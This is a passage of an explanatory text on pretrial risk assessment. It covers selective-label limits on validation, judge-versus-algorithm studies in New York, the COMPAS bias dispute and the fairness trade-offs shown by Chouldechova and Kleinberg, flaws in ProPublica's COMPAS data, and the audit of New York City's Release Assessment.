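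Suppose 1,000 people come before a court. The judges release 700, and 140 of those fail, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. The failure rate among released people is 20 percent. To find the rate if everyone had been released, we would need to know how many of the other 300 would have failed. If none would have, the rate would have been 140 / 1,000, or 14 percent. If all would have, it would have been (140 + 300) / 1,000, or 44 percent. The court's data are consistent with any rate in that range.

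The width of this range always equals the share of people detained, here 30 percentage points. For the PTRA it would be about 50 points, because 111,400 of the 222,296 defendants with scores were never released before trial.

Bechtel and colleagues think detained people are probably riskier than released people, but many are in jail only because they have not paid bail. In Fulton County, nearly 40 percent of the people detained until their cases ended had a failure-to-appear score of only 1 or 2, and nobody observed whether those low scores were right.

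Even among people with the same score, those released may differ from those detained. Suppose 100 people have a score of 6, and the judge releases only the 40 whose relatives come to the hearing and promise to drive them to court. If 12 of the 40 miss a date, the failure rate for a score of 6 in a validation study will be 30 percent. The other 60 have no relatives with a car, so that rate may be a poor guide to how often they would miss court if released.

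Pretrial supervision also makes the tool's accuracy harder to measure. About 39 percent of the New Mexico defendants were supervised, and courts may assign supervision partly because of the score. If supervision works, it lowers the failure rate among high scorers and makes the tool appear less accurate than it is. When Severson and colleagues adjusted for supervision in a separate analysis, higher scores were still associated with worse outcomes. They meant to exclude people who stayed in jail throughout the pretrial period, but the table of their sample lists only 83 percent of cases as released. If some of the people who stayed in jail remained in the data, the misconduct rates above are too low.

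### Ways to narrow the gap

One remedy is to report the range and narrow it with an assumption that readers can judge. If detained people in the example would have failed at no more than twice the rate of released people, or 40 percent, at most 120 of the 300 would have failed. The top of the range then drops from 44 to 26 percent. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried several multiples, up to ten, to check whether their conclusions still held.

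A second remedy uses lenient judges and, like the Philadelphia and Miami study of detention, relies on courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. The outcomes of people released by a lenient judge then suggest how some of the people detained by a stricter judge would have behaved. Suppose the strict judge in the example released 700 of 1,000 people and 140 failed, while a lenient colleague released 900 of a similar 1,000 and 216 failed. Because the colleague detained only 100 people, the failure rate if everyone were released must be between 21.6 and 31.6 percent.

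This also limits how many of the strict judge's 300 detained defendants could have failed. Between 216 and 316 people in the group would have failed if everyone had been released, and 140 of them were in fact released. So between 76 and 176 of the 300 detained defendants would have failed, or 25 to 59 percent. They were therefore riskier than the released group, although possibly not by much.

Researchers can use the same two judges to compare a formula with a person. They start with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and use the formula to pick 200 of them to detain, which lowers the release rate to the strict judge's. If 90 of those 200 had failed, 126 failures remain, 10 percent fewer than the strict judge's 140. Nobody has to guess how any of these defendants would have behaved, because all 900 were actually released. But this method only tests extra detentions, so it can't show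 whether the formula could safely release someone whom even the lenient judge would keep in jail.

Randomised trials test the effect of giving judges a score, which is slightly different from testing how accurately the score predicts. In the Dane County trial, chance determined whether the judge received the PSA report, so researchers could fairly compare outcomes with and without it. But they still could not observe how people detained in either group would have behaved if released. Filling that gap completely would require releasing people by lottery, including some whom every judge considers dangerous, and it is hard to imagine a court agreeing to that.

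### Judges against a formula in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 that led to a pretrial release decision. They trained a machine-learning model to predict failure to appear in court from the charge and criminal record. New York judges may consider only flight risk, so failure to appear was the right outcome to predict, or at least the closest one in the data.

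In their simulation, following the model's ranking reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, quotes the 24.7 percent figure along with an 11.1 percent fall in rearrests, and notes that judges released about half of the highest-risk defendants. Unlike the comparison with a lenient judge, the simulation releases people whom judges had detained, so it has to estimate their conduct from that of released people with similar records.

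Experienced judges do worse than a formula, and the 2017 working-paper version suggests this is because they react to noise as if it were a signal. The evidence comes from a second model, trained to predict what the judges would decide. Judges see things that are missing from the file, such as how the defendant behaves in court, but these seem to mislead them more often than they help.

Judges may base release decisions on more than risk. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may know the risk and think jail would harm him more than it would an older man. Counting that decision as a prediction error would be unfair to the judge.

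Rambachan and Ludwig designed their study to meet this objection, using the same New York data. They looked at the 25 judges with the most cases, who handled 243,118 in total. First they trained a model on people released by other judges and used it to divide defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. Then, for each judge and risk level, they compared the failure rate among released people with the highest failure rate that detained people could have had. They calculated this upper limit from the caseloads of lenient judges, as in the example above.

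A judge who predicts risk accurately may choose any threshold, but then releases people below it and detains people above it. Suppose the people a judge releases from the riskiest level fail 45 percent of the time, while those the judge detains from the safest level would have failed at most 25 percent of the time if released. No single threshold fits both decisions, so the judge must have misjudged somebody's risk. The researchers also let the threshold differ by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony, and they allowed for the judge having any amount of extra information about the defendant.

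On this generous test, at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting failure to appear. The estimate rises to as much as 32 percent depending on which traits are allowed to affect the threshold. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported only the 32 percent figure. When the outcome included rearrests as well as missed court dates, the share was at least 64 percent. The mistakes were concentrated among the safest and riskiest defendants, whom these judges treated too much alike. Their decisions about people in the middle of the risk range passed the test.

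The result depends on the assumption that the judges' other reasons are limited to the traits the study allowed for. A single parent of small children, for example, may be more likely to miss court, but jailing that parent may also do more harm. A judge who released many such parents would look mistaken in these data, because the records do not include family circumstances. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and of that assumption.

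They also found that replacing the mistaken judges with a statistical rule would not always help. The rule did better under most assumptions about how harmful a needless detention is, but over a middle range of assumed harm it did no better than the judges or did worse, judged by the worst result consistent with the data. All these findings describe New York before its 2019 bail reform, and nobody has yet shown that the same errors persist.

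### Laypeople against COMPAS

Another well-known comparison suggested the opposite. Dressel and Farid (2018) took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data that ProPublica had used to audit COMPAS, and gave short descriptions of them to paid online workers with little or no experience of criminal justice. For each defendant, 20 workers predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years.

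According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), the majority vote of the 20 workers was right 67.0 percent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Telling the workers the defendant's race changed their accuracy only slightly, to 66.5 percent. Dressel and Farid also fitted a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 percent of the time, so COMPAS's long questionnaire seemed to have added no accuracy.

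Tan and colleagues examined whether people and COMPAS made different mistakes, in which case combining their predictions might help. Both predicted correctly for 49 percent of defendants and incorrectly for 19 percent. They disagreed on the remaining 32 percent, where each was right about half the time. But defendants in all three groups had similar ages and records, and nothing in the data distinguished those whom both got wrong. The best combined model barely improved on one that used the human predictions and case facts without COMPAS (an AUC of 0.60 against 0.59 for the disputed cases).

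This suggests a limit on how well people or formulas can predict from a short list of facts. It does not show that a judge could do without a formula, and *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem, 2020) explained why. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. In the original, workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, which let them pick up how common reoffending was. Without that feedback, the formulas were clearly more accurate than the workers. The formulas were also more accurate on three other datasets, and when the descriptions included more risk factors.

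A bail court is more like the second version than the first. A judge may not learn for months, if ever, that a released defendant missed a hearing, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done. The judge also decides alone, without 19 colleagues whose guesses could be averaged with the judge's to reduce errors. The experiments still differ from a bail court, since the COMPAS data concern a new offence within two years and the workers had nothing at stake.

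### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

If several formulas are about equally accurate, a court could reasonably adopt any of them, and the choice might determine who is released. The best recent evidence on how often this would happen comes from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of RisCanvi. Prison staff in Catalonia have used this tool since 2009 to advise on parole and sentence conditions. It predicts whether someone leaving prison will return within five years to serve a new sentence, so it is not a pretrial tool.

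Equally accurate models can still disagree about many people. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30 people in 100. If they are all wrong about the same 30, they agree about everyone. If the errors are spread evenly, three of the ten models are wrong about each person. No one then gets the same prediction from all ten, and two models picked at random agree only 53 percent of the time.

Singh and Castillo used 17,542 prison releases to build and test 78 simple point-scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Among people released in 2019, two models picked at random classified the same person the same way 91 percent of the time, far more often than in the worst case. This was true even though the models weighted the same facts quite differently. But for about 30 percent of people, at least one of the 78 models gave a different result from the rest.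 Most of these people scored near the cut-off, where a point or two changes the result.

Pretrial tools could do better or worse. Singh and Castillo stress that they studied one system in one place, and earlier work on the COMPAS data often found more disagreement. They also required every model to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering risk, which may have made the models more alike.

One proposal is to give each person the lowest score that any of a set of models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Before the search for fairer models, the average single model had a false positive rate of 43 percent and a false negative rate of 17 percent. Using the lowest score cut the false positive rate to 28 percent but raised the false negative rate to 31 percent, so it would have failed to flag almost twice as many of the people who did return to prison.

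## Competing measures of fairness and the COMPAS dispute

A risk tool can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes about them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS did this in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that sells COMPAS replied that flagged defendants in both groups had about the same chance of a new arrest. Both statements are correct, and simple algebra shows why they tend to go together when groups have different rearrest rates. It is harder to decide which kind of equality a court should want.

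### ProPublica's audit

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record for misdemeanours, and a friend had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS scored Borden 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. This comparison proves little, because a tool with an AUC of 0.7 gives the wrong order for roughly three in ten pairs of one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, whatever their race.

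ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains the statistical evidence. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, the period used in the vendor's guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count.

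The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The results below are for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in ProPublica's two-year sample.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
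|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45 percent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23 percent). The opposite mistake was more common among white defendants. Of the defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 48 percent of those who were white and 28 percent of those who were Black.

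ProPublica also ran a regression to compare people of the same age and sex with similar records, charges and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. On the separate score for violence, the false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

### The vendor and its defenders reply

Northpointe published a critique of ProPublica's analysis, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers it point by point. Northpointe's main complaint was that ProPublica had ignored base rates. A larger share of Black defendants were arrested again, so any tool that worked would flag a larger share of them. Northpointe thought the right comparison was of error rates among flagged defendants. On ProPublica's own counts, 37 percent of flagged Black defendants and 41 percent of flagged white defendants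 had no new arrest, so a flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. This was true for both groups. If only high scores count, the false positive rates fall to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grows from about two to about three.

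ProPublica misinterpreted the likelihood ratios it calculated for COMPAS. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but its own table shows that 63 percent of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59 percent of flagged white defendants. Black defendants started with higher odds (1.06, compared with 0.65 for white defendants), so their odds were still higher after the smaller multiplication (1.70, compared with 1.45). The ratios do show that a flag was less informative about Black defendants than about white defendants.

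Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data later in 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp is one of the PSA's two designers. The researchers kept 5,278 Black and white defendants and calculated how often people at each risk level were arrested again. They did the same for violent arrests, using the violence score and a smaller sample.

| COMPAS level | New arrest, white | New arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black |
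|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

Black and white defendants had similar rates of new arrest of any kind at every score level except perhaps the lowest. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Once a regression included the score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest regardless of race, which is the usual standard for checking bias in educational and psychological testing. Arrest rates for violence differed more between the groups, although those differences were not statistically significant either. If the differences are real, the violence score understated the chance of arrest for Black defendants compared with white ones.

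Flores and colleagues also called ProPublica's error-rate analysis flawed because it reduced a three-level score to two levels. But when they repeated the analysis in their own sample, they found much the same gap. When medium and high scores both counted as flags, the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When only high scores counted, the rates were 14 and 5 percent. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the numbers but disagree about which ones would show bias.

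### Why both can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the pattern with one equation. Take N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the tool flags all of these except the false negatives, which leaves pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two false positives for every three true positives. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

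FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| False positives (two for every three) | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
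| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged would have misconduct, and the tool flags 60 percent of the people who would have misconduct. Yet among people who would have none, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. This can happen even if nobody designed the tool to be harsher on Group A. Group A has more true positives, and because flags are equally accurate in both groups, it also has more false positives. It also has fewer people who would have no misconduct, so a larger share of them are flagged.

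If the base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. A court could choose which of these measures to leave unequal. If it insisted on equal predictive values and equal false positive rates, it would have to accept very unequal false negative rates. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28 percent to about 70 percent. The court could instead equalise the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. Or it could accept unequal predictive values, so that a flag would indicate a different level of risk in each group, for instance by setting a higher cut-off for one of them.

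Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores stated as probabilities, without a cut-off. Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who do not have it. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

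The reason takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The average score in a group with base rate p is then p × y + (1 − p) × x. In a calibrated group this average must equal p, because the scores match the actual rates. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0. The left side is then 0/0, which does not constrain p.

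Neither exception helps a bail court much. Tools with an AUC of 0.65 are far from perfect prediction. Equal base rates make the three conditions possible but don't guarantee them, and the simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem holds for any method of estimating risk, including a judge's own, so a court would still face the conflict if it stopped using the tool.

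The two results use slightly different definitions of a score meaning the same thing across groups. Even a calibrated score can have unequal predictive values at a cut-off if the flagged people in one group tend to have higher scores. This probably explains part of the difference between the 63 and 59 percent in ProPublica's table. In Flores and colleagues' sample, 46 percent of flagged Black defendants had a high score rather than a medium one, compared with 32 percent of flagged white defendants.

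### What each measure protects

Equal error rates protect people who would have stayed out of trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if such people get higher scores in one group than in the other, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. Chouldechova turned this idea into a measure of harm by assuming that every defendant flagged as high risk receives a fixed extra penalty. If the penalty were 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve an average of 13.5 extra days, and white defendants with no later arrest would serve 7. These figures are hypothetical because judges in Broward County did not follow such a rule.

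Northpointe objected that this measure ignores unequal base rates. ProPublica replied that its regression had adjusted for them, along with age, sex and criminal record. Chouldechova ran a similar check on defendants who had no later arrest. Black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants before any adjustment, and still 1.7 times after adjustment for age, sex, prior record and charge level.

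This doesn't fully answer the charge. COMPAS uses many more facts than the regression did, and two people with similar records who were not later arrested may still have had different chances of being arrested. A better reply is that a base rate describes a group, so while it may explain why a tool produces more false positives among Black defendants, it gives no individual Black defendant a reason to accept a greater chance of being flagged needlessly.

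Another weakness of error rates is that they depend on whom the police arrest. Suppose police arrest 500 more people from Group A for trivial offences, all of whom receive low scores and have no later misconduct. The group's false positive rate falls from 40 percent (200 in 500) to 20 percent (200 in 1,000). By this measure, the tool has become much fairer to Group A, even though the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged and 500 others have been needlessly arrested.

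Calibration means that a score corresponds to the same risk in every group. If the same score meant a 60 percent risk for one race and 45 percent for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with that score differently by race. COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. In ProPublica's data, 61 percent of men with a high rating were arrested again within two years, but only 48 percent of women with the same rating were. A judge who treated them alike would be too hard on the women. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

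Critics argue that calibration entrenches unequal base rates. If one group has more new arrests because it is poorer or because police watch it more closely, the calibrated scores a judge sees will reflect the whole difference. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) adds that tools often meet calibration by default, so requiring it changes little in existing practice. The same work warns that a designer can make a biased score look calibrated by leaving information out, and compares this to redlining, in which lenders judged people by their neighbourhood.

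Suppose half of a group of defendants has a 10 percent risk and the other half a 50 percent risk, and criminal records show which half each defendant is in. A tool that ignores the records and scores everyone at 30 percent is perfectly calibrated. If a bail court detains anyone who scores above 25 percent, it will detain the whole group, including the half with a 10 percent risk.

Flores and colleagues reply that differences in arrest rates reflect the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, not a defect in the test. On this view, hiding the difference would make the score less accurate and do nothing about its causes. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it doesn't settle what a court should do with a score that accurately reflects an injustice. COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, which partly answers the worry about manipulation, because a tool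 that left out useful facts about one group would probably rank its members less well.

Under a single threshold, the court restricts everyone whose estimated risk is above the same figure, so no one faces a stricter standard because of their race. A single threshold also follows from the cost formula C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), as long as each kind of mistake is equally bad whoever it affects. The researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel are among its best-known defenders and prefer it to equal error rates.

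When a larger share of one group falls above a single cut-off, that group has more detention and usually more false positives. Chouldechova is therefore open to different cut-offs for different groups, at least in some cases. In figures from Flores and colleagues, a cut-off of 5 gave a false positive rate of 22 percent for white defendants and 42 percent for Black defendants. A cut-off of 8 gave a rate of 14 percent for Black defendants, so using a cut-off between 5 and 8 for them and 5 for white defendants would bring the two groups' rates close together.

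But if a Black defendant and a white defendant both scored 5, only the white defendant would be flagged, even though both would have about the same chance of a new arrest. Defenders of a single threshold regard this as plainly unequal treatment. They can also partly account for unequal burdens without using race. If three days in jail would make one defendant lose a job but barely affect another, C_FP is higher for the first, which justifies a higher threshold for anyone in that position.

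Statistical parity would require the court to detain the same share of each group. COMPAS was far from parity, flagging 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. The measure protects families and neighbourhoods, which lose people to jail whether or not the flags are right. An auditor can also check it without knowing who was rearrested, which helps if arrest records are biased.

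Few people defend statistical parity as a rule for bail. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and Kleinberg and colleagues say it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. It ignores base rates more plainly than the other measures do. In the invented example, the tool flagged 500 people in Group A and 300 in Group B. To flag 400 in each, the court would have to unflag 100 people in Group A and flag 100 more in Group B, who would very likely be lower risks than the people they replaced.

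Defenders of equal detention rates can reply that some of the difference in base rates may come from policing rather than conduct, and to that extent equal rates would correct a mistake. But the rule removes the whole difference, so this argument works only if someone can say how much of it comes from policing. The court could also equalize the rates by releasing more of Group A without detaining more of Group B. That avoids jailing people to balance the totals, but the court would have to accept more misconduct or find another way to prevent it.

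### Errors in the data

ProPublica published its data, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in the two-year sample. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept people scored after 1 April 2014 only if they had a new arrest, so all 998 of them in the sample had one.

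Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45 to 36 percent. The table shows the effect by race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and all 998 of the extra people had one. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra people had much the same mix of scores as the others who had new arrests.

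The correction weakens the other side's figures more. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues used the same faulty sample, so their reported arrest rates are too high. The gap in predictive value also grows from four percentage points to six. A flag was still somewhat more likely to be correct for a Black defendant than for a white one, but only about half the time for either.

The analysis also has smaller problems. ProPublica dropped 756 people for no clear reason and recorded defendants' ages as of April 2016 instead of the day they were scored. When its reporters checked 400 random cases, they found that about 4 percent matched a person to the wrong records.

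These flaws spread because the file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness research. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that computer scientists should stop using it as a standard test for new methods. They point out that the cut-off for a flag is arbitrary, and that people with and without a new arrest were followed for different lengths of time. As is usual with such data, arrests also stand in for crimes, and the labels are selective. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the file does not clearly show who was detained before trial.

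Bao and colleagues also describe mistakes researchers make when they use the data without learning about the courts. One of the team had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk score as the outcome a defendant would want, apparently because the file codes it as "positive". *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still reports results on the COMPAS data, because the earlier method it set out to improve had used the same data.

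Most of these objections apply to both sides of the original dispute. If new arrests are a biased measure of reoffending, then both the false positive rates and the finding that equal scores meant equal risk are unreliable. The algebra is unaffected because it holds for whatever outcome the records contain.

### How much of this applies to bail

ProPublica and its critics both tested scores for general and violent reoffending. Each pretrial defendant in Broward County also had a COMPAS score for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse. Flores and colleagues considered this a basic error. They said that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, and that a fair test of a pretrial tool would look at pretrial outcomes. ProPublica answered that the county mainly used the scores before trial, so they needed testing in that setting.

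ProPublica is right that a court should know how a score performs in actual use, but the outcome it measured was wrong for bail. The two-year follow-up was much longer than most cases take, so many of the new arrests happened after the case was over, when the judge's decision about release no longer applied. Arrests for missing court did not count, although a judge setting bail has to consider whether the defendant will return. The judge's decision may also have affected the outcome. Barenstein cites evidence that judges in these data responded to the scores and that longer detention changed whether people later reoffended.

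The 45 and 23 percent figures therefore don't estimate how often COMPAS wrongly labels people as dangerous during pretrial release. The similar arrest rates at each level also can't show that the failure-to-appear score means the same thing for Black and white defendants. The PSA has to be audited separately because these COMPAS results aren't evidence about it.

The conflict between the measures applies to any pretrial tool, but its size depends on the local base rates. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 15 percent of another miss a court date, and a flag has a predictive value of 40 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent in both groups. The false positive rates are then 19 and 13 percent. If text-message reminders reduced both base rates to 10 percent, and the predictive value and false negative rate stayed the same, both groups would have a false positive rate of about 8 percent.

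## How a tool in use is audited for bias

Researchers audit a risk tool for bias by comparing its scores and recommendations with what people of each race or sex went on to do. The COMPAS dispute showed that the results depend heavily on choices made before any comparison, such as which outcome to count and for how long. New York City's Release Assessment is a useful example because its developers published their tests in detail and later researchers checked how often judges' decisions matched its recommendations.

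### New York City's tool

A non-profit agency under contract to the city interviews arrested people in the courthouse before their first appearance. New York judges may consider only flight risk, so the Release Assessment predicts only whether the person will attend every court date. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight facts. The list below comes from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). A bench warrant is a judge's order to arrest someone, usually for missing court.

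| Fact | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Last bench warrant: within 1 year / 1–2 years / 2–5 years | 6 / 4 / 3 |
| Two or more bench warrants in five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 2 |
| Misdemeanour convictions in three years: one / two / three or more | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Felony conviction in ten years | 1 |
| Another case pending | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses: under three years / no address | 2 / 5 |
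| No phone | 3 |

The tool makes one of three recommendations, based on the score and the most serious charge. A score of 19 or more always leads to "recommended for release on recognizance", and a score of 11 or less always leads to "not recommended". With a score from 12 to 18, a person charged with a misdemeanour is also recommended for release, while a person charged with a violent felony gets "consider all options". For other felonies, the cutoff between these two recommendations is 16.

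A person with a pending case, a bench warrant from eight months ago and a combined two years at their last two addresses scores 25 − 3 − 6 − 2 = 14. The tool recommends release on recognizance if the charge is misdemeanour shoplifting, and "consider all options" if it is any felony.

### Settling the outcome, the groups and the data

In *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York describe how they built and tested the tool. Marie VanNostrand, who leads Luminosity, also co-designed the PSA. The two organisations counted a failure to appear when a person missed a hearing and the judge issued a bench warrant that took effect. Their data did not show whether the person returned soon afterwards.

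Each group's share of the data depends on how the audit classifies people who belong to more than one group. About 6.6 percent of the arrests in the data were of people who described themselves as both Black and Hispanic. The developers counted them as Black, on the advice of an expert panel that wanted categories close to what a judge would see. Under that rule, 56 percent of the arrests were of Black people and 27 percent were of Hispanic people. Some later research on the tool counts the same people as Hispanic, which changes the shares to about 50 and 33 percent.

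The full dataset covered 1,000,169 arrests from 2009 to 2015. The developers built the formula on half of the cases from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on 70,597 cases from 2014. Testing on separate cases matters because a formula nearly always does best on the data used to build it.

A score can be biased even when race is not an input. A person with a clean record but no address and no phone scores 17 instead of 25, which is too low for a favourable recommendation on a violent felony charge. If homelessness is more common in one group, that group will lose more points, although having no address or phone does help predict missed court dates. The report to the judge shows each answer and the record behind it, so a lawyer can ask for a correction at the hearing.

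### Calibration and error rates

To check calibration, the developers sorted the 2014 cases into ten score ranges and compared how often each group attended every court date. The table shows five of the ranges, with the newer rates from the 2026 guide in the last column.

| Score | Black, 2014 | Hispanic, 2014 | White, 2014 | Everyone, 2014 | Everyone, 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 96% |
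| 21–22 | 86.2% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 89% |
| 16–18 | 75.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 72% |
| 9–11 | 62.3% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 48% |
| 0–3 | 42.7% | 41.0% | 38.8% | 41.7% | 30% |

In eight of the ten score ranges, white people attended court slightly more often than Black people with the same score. A judge who assumed the same attendance rate for both groups would therefore, if anything, be slightly too optimistic about Black defendants. The gaps by sex were larger. Among people with scores of 9 to 11, 65 percent of men attended every court date, compared with 54 percent of women. Correcting this would have made some recommendations stricter for women, and the developers did not change the tool.

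The audit also compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people who attended every court date but had been labeled "not recommended". Under the city's previous tool, from 2003, the rate was 42.0 percent for Black people and 26.6 percent for white people. Under the new one, it was 3.6 and 2.7 percent. Luminosity and the Crime Lab report that the disparity shrank more than tenfold, which is true of the gap in percentage points, but the rate for Black people is still 1.3 times the rate for white people, down from 1.6 times.

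The main change was in the cut-offs. The old tool recommended against release on recognizance in 46 percent of cases and the new one does so in 7 percent, so it produces few false positives in any group. Better prediction can't explain most of the improvement, because the AUC rose only from 0.670 to 0.677.

The drawback is a higher false negative rate, which is not among the four fairness measures the developers adopted. Among people who missed a court date, the share without a "not recommended" label rose from roughly a third to roughly four-fifths, judging by how often released people in each category missed court. A city that wants to release nearly everyone may accept this tradeoff, but an audit that reports only false positives would not show it.

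A tool's calibration can also change over time. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, tested the tool again on cases from 2022 and 2023. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, report that the AUC had risen to 0.796 in that test, which is well above the usual range for pretrial tools. They also report that 90 percent of the released people whom the tool had recommended for recognizance attended every court date.

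However, court attendance among people with low scores had fallen well below the 2014 rates. In March 2026 the agency updated the rates it gives to judges, lowering the figure for scores of 9 to 11 from 63 in 100 to 48. The old and new rates are not quite comparable, because the 2014 rates include estimates for people who stayed in jail. But those people were probably riskier than average, so leaving them out should have raised the new rates.

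### People the court never released

In the 2014 cases, 18.1 percent of Black defendants and 12.7 percent of white defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. For the calibration table, the developers imputed the missing outcomes of these defendants. They trained a second model on a separate half of the 2009–2013 cases and used it to estimate what each jailed person would have done if released. If judges noticed something that the records omit, these estimates will probably be furthest off for Black defendants, because a larger share of them were jailed.

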